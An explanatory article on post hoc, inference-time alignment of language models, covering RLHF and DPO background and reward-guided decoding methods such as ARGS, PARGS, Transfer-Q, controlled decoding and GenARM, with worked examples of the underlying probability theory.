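# Post hoc alignment: adapting a trained language model to new reward signals without retraining

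## The proposal to align a model after it has been trained

Post hoc alignment is a family of methods for changing how a trained language model behaves without changing the model itself. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The usual way to make a model helpful or safe is to train it further, which changes the weights. Post hoc methods instead change the text that goes in, the calculation while it runs, or the selection of what comes out. In many of them, a separate model scores possible answers, and the scores guide or filter the output. Researchers also call the approach inference-time, test-time or decoding-time alignment, where "inference" means running a trained model.

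In *ARGS*, Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) proposed post hoc alignment as a research direction, hoping it would lead to "more efficient and safer AI systems in real-world applications". The question is whether such adjustments work as well as training and hold up as well against deliberate attempts to break them.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A simple rule picks one, adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text until the answer is complete. The picking step is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. None of these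 rules changes the model's weights. The probabilities are available before a token is picked, so one can also change them at that point.

Training sets a model's weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm runs the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

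A pretrained model completes text, which isn't quite the same as answering questions. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and John McCain, as if filling in a list. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

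That further training is called fine-tuning. The simplest kind, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. People have to write those answers, and for many qualities they find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Most alignment work therefore starts from comparisons between answers.

### From preferences to new weights

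The raw material is a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person chose. From many such pairs engineers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into a single number. The difficulty is that the data contain choices and no numbers. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B, for prompt x, is

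$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give even odds. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Only differences count, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out: add the same constant to every score and nothing changes. A reward of 6 therefore means nothing on its own.

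A reward model only estimates what people like. In the ARGS experiments, the main reward model agreed with the human choice on about three quarters of the held-out pairs of responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses these scores to fine-tune the language model. OpenAI's researchers set out the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where they turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT. After supervised fine-tuning and the training of a reward model comes a loop. The language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The loop seeks the model π that maximises

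$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here y is the response and π_ref is the model before the loop began. The KL divergence, D_KL, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the weight of this penalty against the reward. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores become unreliable.

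Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the loop. They showed that the language model's own probabilities can stand in for the score. Up to a term that cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. Put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and the result is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

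$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_A - g_B)\big), \qquad g_A = \log \pi(A \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)$$

Here A is the chosen response, B is the rejected one, and g_A and g_B are the amounts by which training has raised the log-probability of each. Training on this loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Lambert roughly estimates that this method, DPO for short, reaches 80% or more of the final performance and costs far less to run. Like PPO, it produces a new set of weights.

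### The argument of the ARGS paper

Khanov and colleagues begin by criticizing PPO as unstable and resource-intensive. This was a common view. Rafailov and colleagues had called RLHF "complex and often unstable" and proposed a better way of training.

The more distinctive complaint is that PPO trains the reward into the weights, so the finished model reflects whatever the reward model scored highly at the time of training. If new data arrive on what users like, or a customer wants something different, the reward model changes and the whole PPO run has to be repeated.

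The reward model is separate from the language model and can score any text, including unfinished text, so one can use it during decoding. At each step, ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) adds a weighted reward to the language model's own score for each of the most likely next tokens, then chooses a token based on the totals. With the weight at zero, this is ordinary decoding. The language model, here called the base model, stays frozen, whether it comes straight from pretraining or has already had some fine-tuning. When the reward changes, one swaps the reward model. Khanov and colleagues conclude that models could follow new reward signals and user requirements without extensive retraining. In their ethics statement, they add that small institutions and businesses could tailor models they have no means of training.

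"Without retraining" applies only to the base model. Somebody still has to train the reward model, which took 112,000 pairs of responses in the main experiments. Khanov and colleagues had also fine-tuned the base model on the preferred responses before guiding it. A really new requirement would need new preference data and another training run for the reward model. The method avoids reinforcement learning and the need to alter a model that may be too big to train. The reward model can be much smaller than the model it guides. In one set-up, a reward model of 125 million parameters guided a base model of 2.7 billion.

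The proposal bundles together three promises, and the evidence in the paper for each is quite different.

The main argument for post hoc alignment is that it lets a model adapt quickly. Khanov and colleagues guided the same base models with two reward models, one of 125 million parameters and one of 350 million. Both reward models were trained on Stanford Human Preferences, the dataset also used to fine-tune the base models, so swapping them didn't change the objective. No experiment tested whether a frozen model's behaviour would follow a new goal. Swapping reward models may also require some tuning, since the best weight on the reward can differ between pairings of base model and reward model. Khanov and colleagues used 1.5 for one family of models and 2 for another.

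They reported rewards comparable to those of PPO. With ten candidate tokens per step and the 2.7-billion-parameter model, generating an answer took 1.9 times as long as under greedy decoding. Guided decoding adds this time to every answer, whereas fine-tuning is done once for each reward. The paper does not compare the total computation, which depends on how many answers the model gives before the reward changes. Guided decoding would probably suit a research group with a few thousand queries and a new objective every week, while fine-tuning would probably suit a company serving millions of people with one stable objective.

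The savings also depend on which kind of training is avoided. The hundreds of millions of dollars cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* are the cost of building a leading system from scratch, which nobody proposes to repeat for each new preference. The same report gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for one fine-tuning run, in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) advocate leaving the weights alone, but acknowledge that adapters, small trainable add-ons to a frozen network, can make fine-tuning much cheaper. They reply that fine-tuning still needs data and access to the weights. The point about access seems stronger, since preference-trained reward models also need data.

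Safety got the least attention. The main dataset, HH-RLHF, records human choices about which responses are more helpful and harmless, and GPT-4 judged responses partly on harmlessness, but both combine harmlessness with other qualities in a single overall score. Khanov and colleagues hoped the research programme would make models safer, but they didn't measure how often the guided model refused dangerous requests or try to trick it. The two conversations that illustrate the method in the body of the paper are about Christmas lights and job interviews.

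### Earlier work on steering text

The mechanism was used for controlled text generation, such as getting a model to write on a given topic or in a positive tone, before it was used for alignment. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attached a small "attribute model" to a pretrained language model. The simplest attribute models were a user-supplied word list or a single trained layer about a hundred-thousandth the size of the language model. As the language model generated text, their system (PPLM) calculated how its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs, would have to change to make the attribute more likely. PPLM then shifted the activations in that direction without changing the model's weights.

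Systems published in 2021 adjusted the token probabilities instead. According to *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024), GeDi, by Ben Krause and colleagues, trains small language models on text of particular classes and guides the large model by contrasting those classes. A token becomes more probable if it is more typical of the wanted class than of the unwanted one. Kevin Yang and Dan Klein's FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. DExperts, by Alisa Liu and colleagues, adds the scores of a small "expert" model trained on desirable text and subtracts those of an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text.

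*Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (2022) already listed among PPLM's advantages that users can replace the attribute model at test time without retraining, and can combine several attribute models at once.

Khanov and colleagues replaced the scorer for topic or tone with a reward model trained on human preferences, using the pairwise loss familiar from RLHF, so that the signal PPO would have trained against could act on the text directly. Haikang Deng and Colin Raffel had much the same idea in 2023 but trained their reward model differently. The approach has since become a standard category. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) divides language model alignment into two families, RLHF and inference-time alignment, and cites ARGS for the latter. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models at Test Time* (2026) defines the category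 to include adapting a frozen model to "new objectives, distribution shifts, or evolving user preferences", which is almost the same goal as that of ARGS.

### Where one can intervene

Reward-guided decoding is one way to align a model without changing its weights. Pan and colleagues sort such methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding. A slightly finer division gives five places where a method can act.

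| Place | What changes | Example | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Instructions or sample answers go in with the user's request | A few model answers and a written instruction | Ordinary use |
| The activations | Intermediate values inside the running model | PPLM | The model's internals |
| The token probabilities | The scores of candidate tokens, before one is picked | GeDi, ARGS | The model's next-token scores |
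| The choice among responses | Which of several complete answers the user receives | Best-of-N: draw N answers, return the one with the highest reward | Several answers per request |
| A check on the output | Whether an answer goes out, goes back for revision or stays blocked | A filter for harmful content | The finished text |

The boundary between methods that work on individual tokens and methods that work on complete answers is loose. TreeBoN, which Pan and colleagues describe, falls somewhere between the two because it scores partial responses, drops the weak ones and extends the rest.

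The last column matters for the promise to small institutions. Prompts and output checks can align models whose weights are out of reach, an advantage that proponents often claim for post hoc methods in general and that *PITA* (2025) makes part of its case. But Pan and colleagues note that methods acting during decoding often need access to the model's internals, which rules them out for many closed systems. A small firm that rents a commercial model and sees only finished answers can write instructions, choose among responses and filter them, but it can't run ARGS, which requires a model it can download or a provider that shares the token scores.

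The term "post-training" can also be confusing, because AI laboratories use it for a stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the second stage, after pretraining, and both PPO and DPO belong to it. But some papers also apply the term to methods that leave the model's weights unchanged, as post hoc alignment does. Khanov and colleagues write of "post-training adjustments" when they mean adjustments during decoding, and *PITA* presents a method with frozen weights as a contribution to "LLM post-training". If a company announces that better post-training has made its model safer, that is evidence for training-time alignment, not post hoc alignment.

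### Alignment on the fly

The most energetic advocate of the approach has probably been Furong Huang, who leads a laboratory at the University of Maryland. In *Alignment on the Fly*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Huang (2025) said she would like to work with a model of 400 billion parameters but can afford to train one of only 7 billion, "if I'm lucky". She also argued that users want different things and that being helpful can conflict with being harmless, yet no one can train a separate model for every combination of preferences. One base model could serve everybody if it were guided from outside by several reward functions, whose weights can be set as needed.

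Huang also acknowledged a flaw in earlier methods. They used an ordinary reward model, which learns to score complete responses, to choose the next token of an incomplete one, and she called this "not correct". The correct procedure is to complete the response for each candidate token and score the result, but generating a 500-token response this way takes 14 hours. Her group's system, GenARM, uses an autoregressive reward model that scores each next token directly, which cuts the time to 20 seconds. In a later talk, *Rethinking Test-Time Thinking*, Huang presented GenARM as a way to get token-level alignment "without retraining".

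Her last argument goes beyond the ARGS paper. She called safety for generative AI a "cat-and-mouse game" in which attackers study a model's training and find ways around it. A defence trained into the weights cannot change until the next training run, whereas one that acts at test time could change as soon as the attack does.

This is attractive, and it might well be right for someone who runs a model as a service. However, she offered it in the talk as a position, and none of the results she presented there involved an attacker. Changing a defence quickly also requires that somebody has noticed the attack and has a scorer that recognises it, so faster swapping of reward models may not help the defender much. Keeping the defence outside the weights is not enough by itself. Static filters do that too, and course slides from the UMD Huang Lab criticise them as brittle to simple perturbations.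 If Huang is right, the benefit comes from constant updating, which takes continuing work. The argument also assumes that the defender controls the decoding. Anyone who downloads the base model can run it without the reward model, leaving only whatever safety the weights contain.

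## Theory: how reweighting outputs can stand in for training

RLHF updates a model's weights over many rounds to find the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. The optimal distribution over responses can be written as a formula in which the base model's probability for each response is multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Sampling from this reweighted distribution in some other way therefore achieves the goal of training without changing the weights. This is fairly easy to approximate for whole responses, but the exact calculation is intractable when generating one token at a time, and the methods in this field differ mainly in what they use instead.

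### The formula for the best distribution

With the base model as π_ref, the distribution that maximises the RLHF objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z only rescales the products so that they sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues derive the formula in a few lines. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π, so the whole objective is one average, that of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

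$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \min_{\pi}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) - \log Z(x)$$

We get the right-hand side by using the definition of π* to replace r/β. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best π is π*.

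Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, one curt, one plain and one detailed. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a reward model that favours detail scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the factors exp(r/β) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing these by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the new probabilities. For another user who prefers short answers, the rewards would be reversed.

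| Answer | Base probability | Reward for detail | Reweighted | Reward for brevity | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Plain | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Detailed | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.02 |

Both users get their answers from the same frozen model. Only the rewards differ.

The formula balances reward against divergence from the base model. Always giving the detailed answer would earn a reward of 2, but the KL divergence would be log(1/0.1) = 2.30 (natural logarithms throughout), so the objective would be −0.30. The unchanged base model scores 0.50 and the reweighted distribution scores 0.77. A smaller β reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model. At β = 0.5, the probabilities for the user who likes detail become 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

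Training and reweighting have the same target, but they may not get equally close to it. PPO approaches the target by trial and error, while a post hoc method relies on whatever approximation it uses. The reweighting formula also takes the reward as given, so any errors in the reward carry over into the target. Because the formula only multiplies the base model's probabilities, a response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero however high its reward.

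Z is easy to calculate by hand when there are only three answers. But a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and Rafailov and colleagues say that even estimating Z takes a lot of computation. DPO doesn't need to estimate Z because the term containing it cancels, but this cancellation doesn't help someone who wants to generate text.

### Best-of-N as a distribution

The simplest way to avoid computing Z is best-of-N, which returns the top-scoring of N complete responses. It computes no probabilities, but it still samples from a new distribution, which we can calculate in the example. With N = 4 and the rewards for detail, the user gets the curt answer only if all four draws are curt, which has probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. The probability that no draw is detailed is 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the user gets the detailed answer with probability 0.34 and the plain one with probability 0.66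 − 0.13 = 0.53.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same reward, then

$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Under best-of-4, the detailed answer is about as likely as under reweighting with β = 1, but the curt answer is less than half as likely, and the plain answer is more likely by the same amount of probability. Best-of-4 depends only on the order of the rewards. If the detailed answer scored 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would behave exactly as before, while the reweighting formula would choose the detailed answer almost every time. Best-of-N is therefore insensitive to how a reward model scales its scores, but it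 also ignores how much better one answer is than another.

Best-of-N is therefore close to the optimal distribution, but not identical to it. In the example, it gives an average reward of 1.21 at a KL divergence of 0.52, while reweighting with β chosen to match that divergence gives 1.26.

Researchers long calculated the divergence of best-of-N with the formula log N − (N−1)/N. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. For N = 4, the formula gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.52. The gap can be far larger if the base model has only two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true divergence then never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000 and keeps growing. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that N draws almost never include the same one twice. This is usually true of long answers, but not of answers to yes-or-no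 questions.

The bound also implies that the number of draws, N, must grow exponentially with the divergence from the base model, since multiplying N by ten adds at most about 2.3 to the divergence. The win rate flattens as N grows. Beirami and colleagues prove that a best-of-N response beats a single fresh draw, as judged by the same reward, at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for N = 4 and 99% for N = 100.

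### Why the next token is harder

Best-of-N must finish every candidate before showing the user anything, and then discards all but one. Guiding the text token by token would avoid both drawbacks, but requires the next-token probabilities that the optimal distribution implies.

They follow from adding up. The probability that the response continues with token v is the total probability, under π*, of all complete responses that begin with the text so far and then v. Taking out the base model's probability for v leaves

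$$\pi^*(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{continuations} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where y_{<t} is the text so far. The weight on a token is the average of exp(reward/β) over everything the base model might write after it.

Suppose the base model assigns equal probability to two candidate tokens, A and B. A response that continues from A always gets a reward of 1, while one that continues from B gets 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the expected reward is 1 in both cases. With β = 1, the weight on A is e ≈ 2.72, and the weight on B is (1 + 7.39)/2 ≈ 4.19. The optimal distribution therefore gives A a probability of 0.39 and B a probability of 0.61.

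B should get the higher probability because the guidance also applies to later tokens. After B, the same rule picks the better of the two endings 88% of the time. An opening that could lead to a very good ending is therefore worth more when the guidance continues.

Averaging over two endings is easy, but a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁷⁷ different continuations of 128 tokens. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) write the optimal next-token probability as a ratio of two sums over continuations. The number of terms in each sum grows exponentially with the length of the response, so they conclude that exact sampling is infeasible. Every method for guiding single tokens has to use a substitute for the average, and the example with A and B is a convenient test of how good the substitute is.

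### Scoring unfinished text: ARGS

ARGS takes the most direct route and asks an ordinary reward model to score the unfinished text. Khanov and colleagues define the score of a candidate token v as

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t}, v)$$

where LM is the base model's own score for the token and w is the weight on the reward. ARGS computes this score for the k most likely tokens, attaching each in turn to the text so far. The greedy version appends the token with the highest total. The stochastic version draws a token with probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the draw is.

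If LM is the logarithm of the base probability and τ is 1, exp(s) equals the base probability times exp(w·r). This has the same form as the optimal rule, with w in place of 1/β. However, the reward term in the optimal rule averages over complete responses, while ARGS uses a single value for the incomplete response.

In return, the method needs little computation. Each token takes one run of the base model and k runs of the reward model. Both models can reuse most of their computation from the previous token, so the total is about k times that of ordinary decoding if they are similar in size. Khanov and colleagues found little difference between k = 10 and k = 40, and found that the average reward rises with w up to a point and then falls. They suspect that a large w favours short-term reward over where the text is heading.

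A deeper problem with scoring unfinished text is that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses can give a partial response any score, as Rashid and colleagues prove. Their proof treats a text's reward as the sum of its tokens' rewards. Training on complete responses constrains the totals, but each total can be divided among the tokens in countless ways with the same training loss.

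A reward model could score every unfinished text at 0 and every finished text correctly, and no preference data over complete responses would expose a fault in it. ARGS guided by this model would write exactly as the unguided base model does until the last token, when the guidance can no longer change much.

The theorem concerns only what the training loss rules out, and real reward models are unlikely to score partial responses so badly. They are trained on complete responses of many lengths, so they will probably score half an answer somewhat like a short answer. In experiments by Khanov and colleagues, guidance by partial scores raised the average reward by about 20% over greedy decoding. Although the same reward model did the guiding and the grading, uninformative scores would not have produced this gain.

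Rashid and colleagues tried to measure the problem with 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs to 25% of their length, a quarter to 50% and a quarter to 75%, and left the rest uncut. Two people then picked the more promising text in each pair. The reward model's preference matched theirs on 80% of the uncut pairs, but only on 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than chance. This drop fits the theorem, but with only ten pairs at each length, and fewer after ties were removed, the exact figures mean very little. People also find unfinished summaries hard to compare, which may explain some of the disagreement.

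### Training on prefixes: PARGS

The obvious repair is to train the reward model on partial text. Rashid and colleagues call their version PARGS. They cut both responses in a pair to the same length i and assume that the opening of the preferred response is the preferred opening. The loss is the usual one, applied to openings:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w^{1:i}) - r(x, y_l^{1:i})\big)$$

where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one. They use a random selection of lengths to keep the computation down, which makes the training set 1.5 to 2 times its original size. Decoding works as in ARGS, except that PARGS samples the next token where the main version of ARGS takes the top one.

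The labels on openings can be misleading, because a bad answer can start well. Rashid and colleagues prove a lemma that, given unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the difference between two openings' scores reflects the probability that the response containing the first is preferable to the response containing the second. The misleading labels average out, so an opening scores high if it usually belongs to winning responses. That is a sensible meaning for a partial score, although the assumption of unlimited data is never met in practice.

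It is still not the optimal weight. In the example, a response through A scores 1. It loses to a response ending in 2 about as often as it beats one ending in 0, so A and B get equal scores and PARGS gives each a probability of 0.50. The optimal probabilities are 0.39 for A and 0.61 for B.

Rashid and colleagues also work out which distribution PARGS does sample from. The probability of the next token is proportional to a ratio of two RLHF policies ("policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions, here a language model):

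$$\pi(y^i \mid x, y^{1:i-1}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF},\,i}(y^{1:i} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF},\,i-1}(y^{1:i-1} \mid x)}$$

Here π_RLHF,i is the optimal policy for texts exactly i tokens long. The ratio is not an ordinary conditional probability, because the two policies don't come from a single consistent model. For example, the policies for ten-token and nine-token texts assign different probabilities to the same nine-token opening. PARGS therefore generates a response from a combination of policies, one for each length, and this combination matches no single model that PPO or DPO is meant to produce.

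Rashid and colleagues defend this as a necessary trade-off and argue that none of these policies is better than the others, since they merely reflect different lengths. The argument that the trade-off is necessary is convincing. Treating the policies as equally good seems too generous, because people read finished responses, so the policy for finished responses is surely the one that matters. The patchwork would reduce to that policy if exp(r/β) for each opening equalled the average of exp(r/β) over its possible next tokens, but applying this condition all the way to the end of the text leads back to the intractable average.

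### Completing every candidate: Transfer-Q

One way to avoid scoring partial text is to complete it first. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) starts from what reinforcement learning calls Q*, the expected reward from a choice if every later choice is optimal. Finding Q* for a token requires completing the response with an optimal model, which is what one is trying to build. *Transfer Q* instead completes the response with a model that somebody has already aligned.

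Transfer-Q chooses each token in four steps. The borrowed model proposes k candidate tokens, then generates a complete response from each one. An ordinary reward model, which is built to score complete responses, scores all k of them. Transfer-Q then multiplies the borrowed model's probability for each candidate by exp(score/α), where α sets the strength of the guidance, and samples the next token in proportion to the results.

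Chakraborty and colleagues use the term direct transfer for the case where the borrowed model is already aligned to the right reward. This is an odd case for post hoc alignment because it depends on the training that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. It also applies the reward twice, once through the borrowed model's probabilities and once through the scores. In the example, a perfectly aligned model with β = 1 would choose A and B with probabilities 0.39 and 0.61, which is already optimal. Transfer-Q with α = 1, using average scores, then shifts these probabilities to 0.23 and 0.77.

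Indirect transfer is closer to the original idea of following a new reward. Suppose that the borrowed model is optimal for an old reward. Then the optimal model for the new one satisfies

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{new}}(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{old}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

which divides out the old preference and multiplies in the new one. The three answers show it at work. Take the model aligned to detail, with probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and multiply by exp(2), 1 and exp(−2). After rescaling, the result is 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02, precisely the distribution for the user who likes brevity. One doesn't even need a record of the old reward, because the ratio between the aligned model's probabilities and those of the model it started from reveals it, up to a constant for each prompt. Transfer-Q uses the same relation to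 reweight the scores of completions that the borrowed model writes.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove two bounds for direct transfer. The first limits the shortfall in reward, compared with a policy that maximizes reward without the penalty, to β times the KL divergence between that policy and the base model, minus a nonnegative correction. This guarantees a small shortfall when β is small or the base model is already nearly ideal. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the main term is 2.3 but rewards only range from 0 to 2, so the bound is uninformative unless the correction is large. The second bound limits the divergence from the base model to (1/β + T/α) times the maximum reward, where T is the number of tokens, so it allows more divergence for longer responses.

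Speed is the greater difficulty. According to Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, the published implementation adds only 20 tokens to each candidate before scoring it, rather than completing the response, so the reward model again scores partial text. Even with this shortcut, they measured 131 seconds for a 128-token response, compared with under 8 for ARGS.

### Learning what an opening is worth: controlled decoding

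Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, do the completing in advance and train a model to remember the outcome. Their prefix scorer estimates a value V for any unfinished text: the average reward of the finished response if the base model writes the rest. The next token then follows the rule

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\big(\lambda\, V(x, y_{<t}, v)\big)$$

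where λ, like w, stands in for 1/β.

Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. The simpler one follows the earlier system FUDGE. The base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores them, and the scorer learns to predict the final reward from each partial response. The reward for any one response is a noisy estimate of a partial response's value, but the errors average out over many responses. Mudgal and colleagues prove that training converges toward the same solutions as it would with the true values.

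The other way, CD-Q, adjusts the scorer until its values satisfy a consistency condition. The value of an opening must equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and the value of a complete text must equal its reward. CD-Q can learn from scored responses from any source, but it needs the base model's probabilities to compute the average.

Mudgal and colleagues prove that the controlled decoding rule is optimal for their own objective, which penalizes KL divergence one token at a time and credits each token with the reward expected if the unguided base model writes the rest. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the one behind RLHF and DPO. In the example, V is 1 for both tokens, so controlled decoding chooses each with probability 0.50 and ignores the higher reward that further guidance could obtain after B. The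 exact rule averages exp(r/β), whereas controlled decoding takes the exponential of the average of r/β, which is never larger.

After B, the rule still picks the good ending 88% of the time. It scores 1.22 on the RLHF objective, compared with 1.00 for the unguided base model and 1.24 for the optimum, so it achieves most of the available gain. The loss relative to the optimum will be small whenever the possible endings differ little in reward compared with β, and larger when a few rare endings are far better than the rest.

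V describes how one particular base model finishes its texts, so a different base model has different values. Rashid and colleagues consider this a drawback of the method, because each new base model requires fresh responses and a retrained scorer. Mudgal and colleagues report that their scorer also helped a base model that was not used to train it. The theory does not guarantee this, but two models that write similar text presumably have similar values.

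The scorer can also choose between blocks of text: the base model writes K versions of the next M tokens, the scorer picks the best, and the base model continues from there. This method is a middle ground between guiding individual tokens and best-of-N. The bound on its KL divergence is the best-of-N bound times the number of blocks. With four versions of each of four blocks, the bound is about 2.5, which ordinary best-of-N reaches with 34 complete responses. Consistently with this, Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing by blocks can reach a given reward with up to ten times fewer candidates. The user also sees the first words as soon as the first block is ready.

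### A reward that comes in tokens: GenARM

GenARM, the system that Huang presented as the remedy for partial scores, changes the form of the reward model itself. Xu and colleagues use a second language model, π_r, and define the reward of a response as the logarithm of its probability under that model:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The autoregressive reward model defines a response's total reward as a sum over its tokens, so each token has its own reward. Training uses the usual pairs of complete responses and Bradley-Terry loss, with each sum multiplied by a scaling constant. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training took about 4% longer than for a conventional reward model.

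To generate text, GenARM multiplies two sets of next-token probabilities and rescales:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

Generating each token takes one forward pass of the base model and one of the reward model π_r, which scores all candidate tokens at once.

The arithmetic is close to that of DPO, which also uses a log-probability as the reward but measures it relative to the base model. Xu and colleagues leave the base model out of training, so one reward model can guide various base models, including much larger ones, if they use the same tokenizer.

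A log-probability is a peculiar kind of reward. It is never positive, and the probabilities behind it must sum to 1 over all responses. One might worry that many preferences don't fit into this mould. Xu and colleagues prove that they all do. Only differences between rewards count, for the preferences and, as Rafailov and colleagues had shown, for the optimal policy too. Rewards that differ by the same amount for every response to a prompt are therefore equivalent. Now take any reward r and subtract the logarithm of the sum of exp(r) over all responses:

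$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_{z} \exp r(x,z)$$

The amount subtracted is the same for every response to the prompt, so the new reward is equivalent to the old one. The new reward's exponentials sum to 1, so it is the log-probability of some model. For the three answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the amount is log 11.1 = 2.41, which leaves −2.41, −1.41 and −0.41, the logarithms of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward whose exponentials sum to 1.

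The theorem also shows how GenARM avoids a problem that Rashid and colleagues found in ordinary reward models, which can score every complete response correctly and still score partial responses arbitrarily. GenARM's reward model, π_r, is a probability distribution, so its probabilities for complete responses determine its probabilities for partial ones.

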